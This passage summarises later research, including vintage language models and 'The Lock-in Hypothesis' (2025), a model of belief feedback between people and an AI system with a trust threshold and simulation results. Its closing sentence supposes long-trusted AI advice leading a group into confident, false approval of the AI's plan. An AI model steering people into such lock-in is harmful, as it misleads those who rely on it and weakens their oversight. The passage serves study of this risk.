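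Later work took up two parts of the project separately. Vintage models such as talkie replaced the retrained modern ones, and removed much of the later knowledge, though not all of it. *The Lock-in Hypothesis* (2025) took up the fear that people and AI systems would reinforce each other's opinions. It models a group of N agents who learn from an AI system that also learns from them, with λ₁ and λ₂ standing for how much the people and the AI trust each other. The group's beliefs behave differently on either side of the threshold

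(N − 1) × λ₁ × λ₂ = 1.

In simulations with the left side at 0.9, the group's shared belief moved towards the truth. At 1.0 it still did, but the group became overconfident. At 1.1 the belief settled on a false value in all 15 runs.

Larger groups reach the threshold with less trust. In a group of 101, trust of 0.1 in each direction is enough, and in a group of 10,001, trust of 0.01 is enough. The agents are mathematical idealisations, and it isn't obvious how to measure a real person's trust on this scale. But the model describes how people who have taken an AI system's advice for years could all come to approve of its plan and feel certain about it even though they were wrong.
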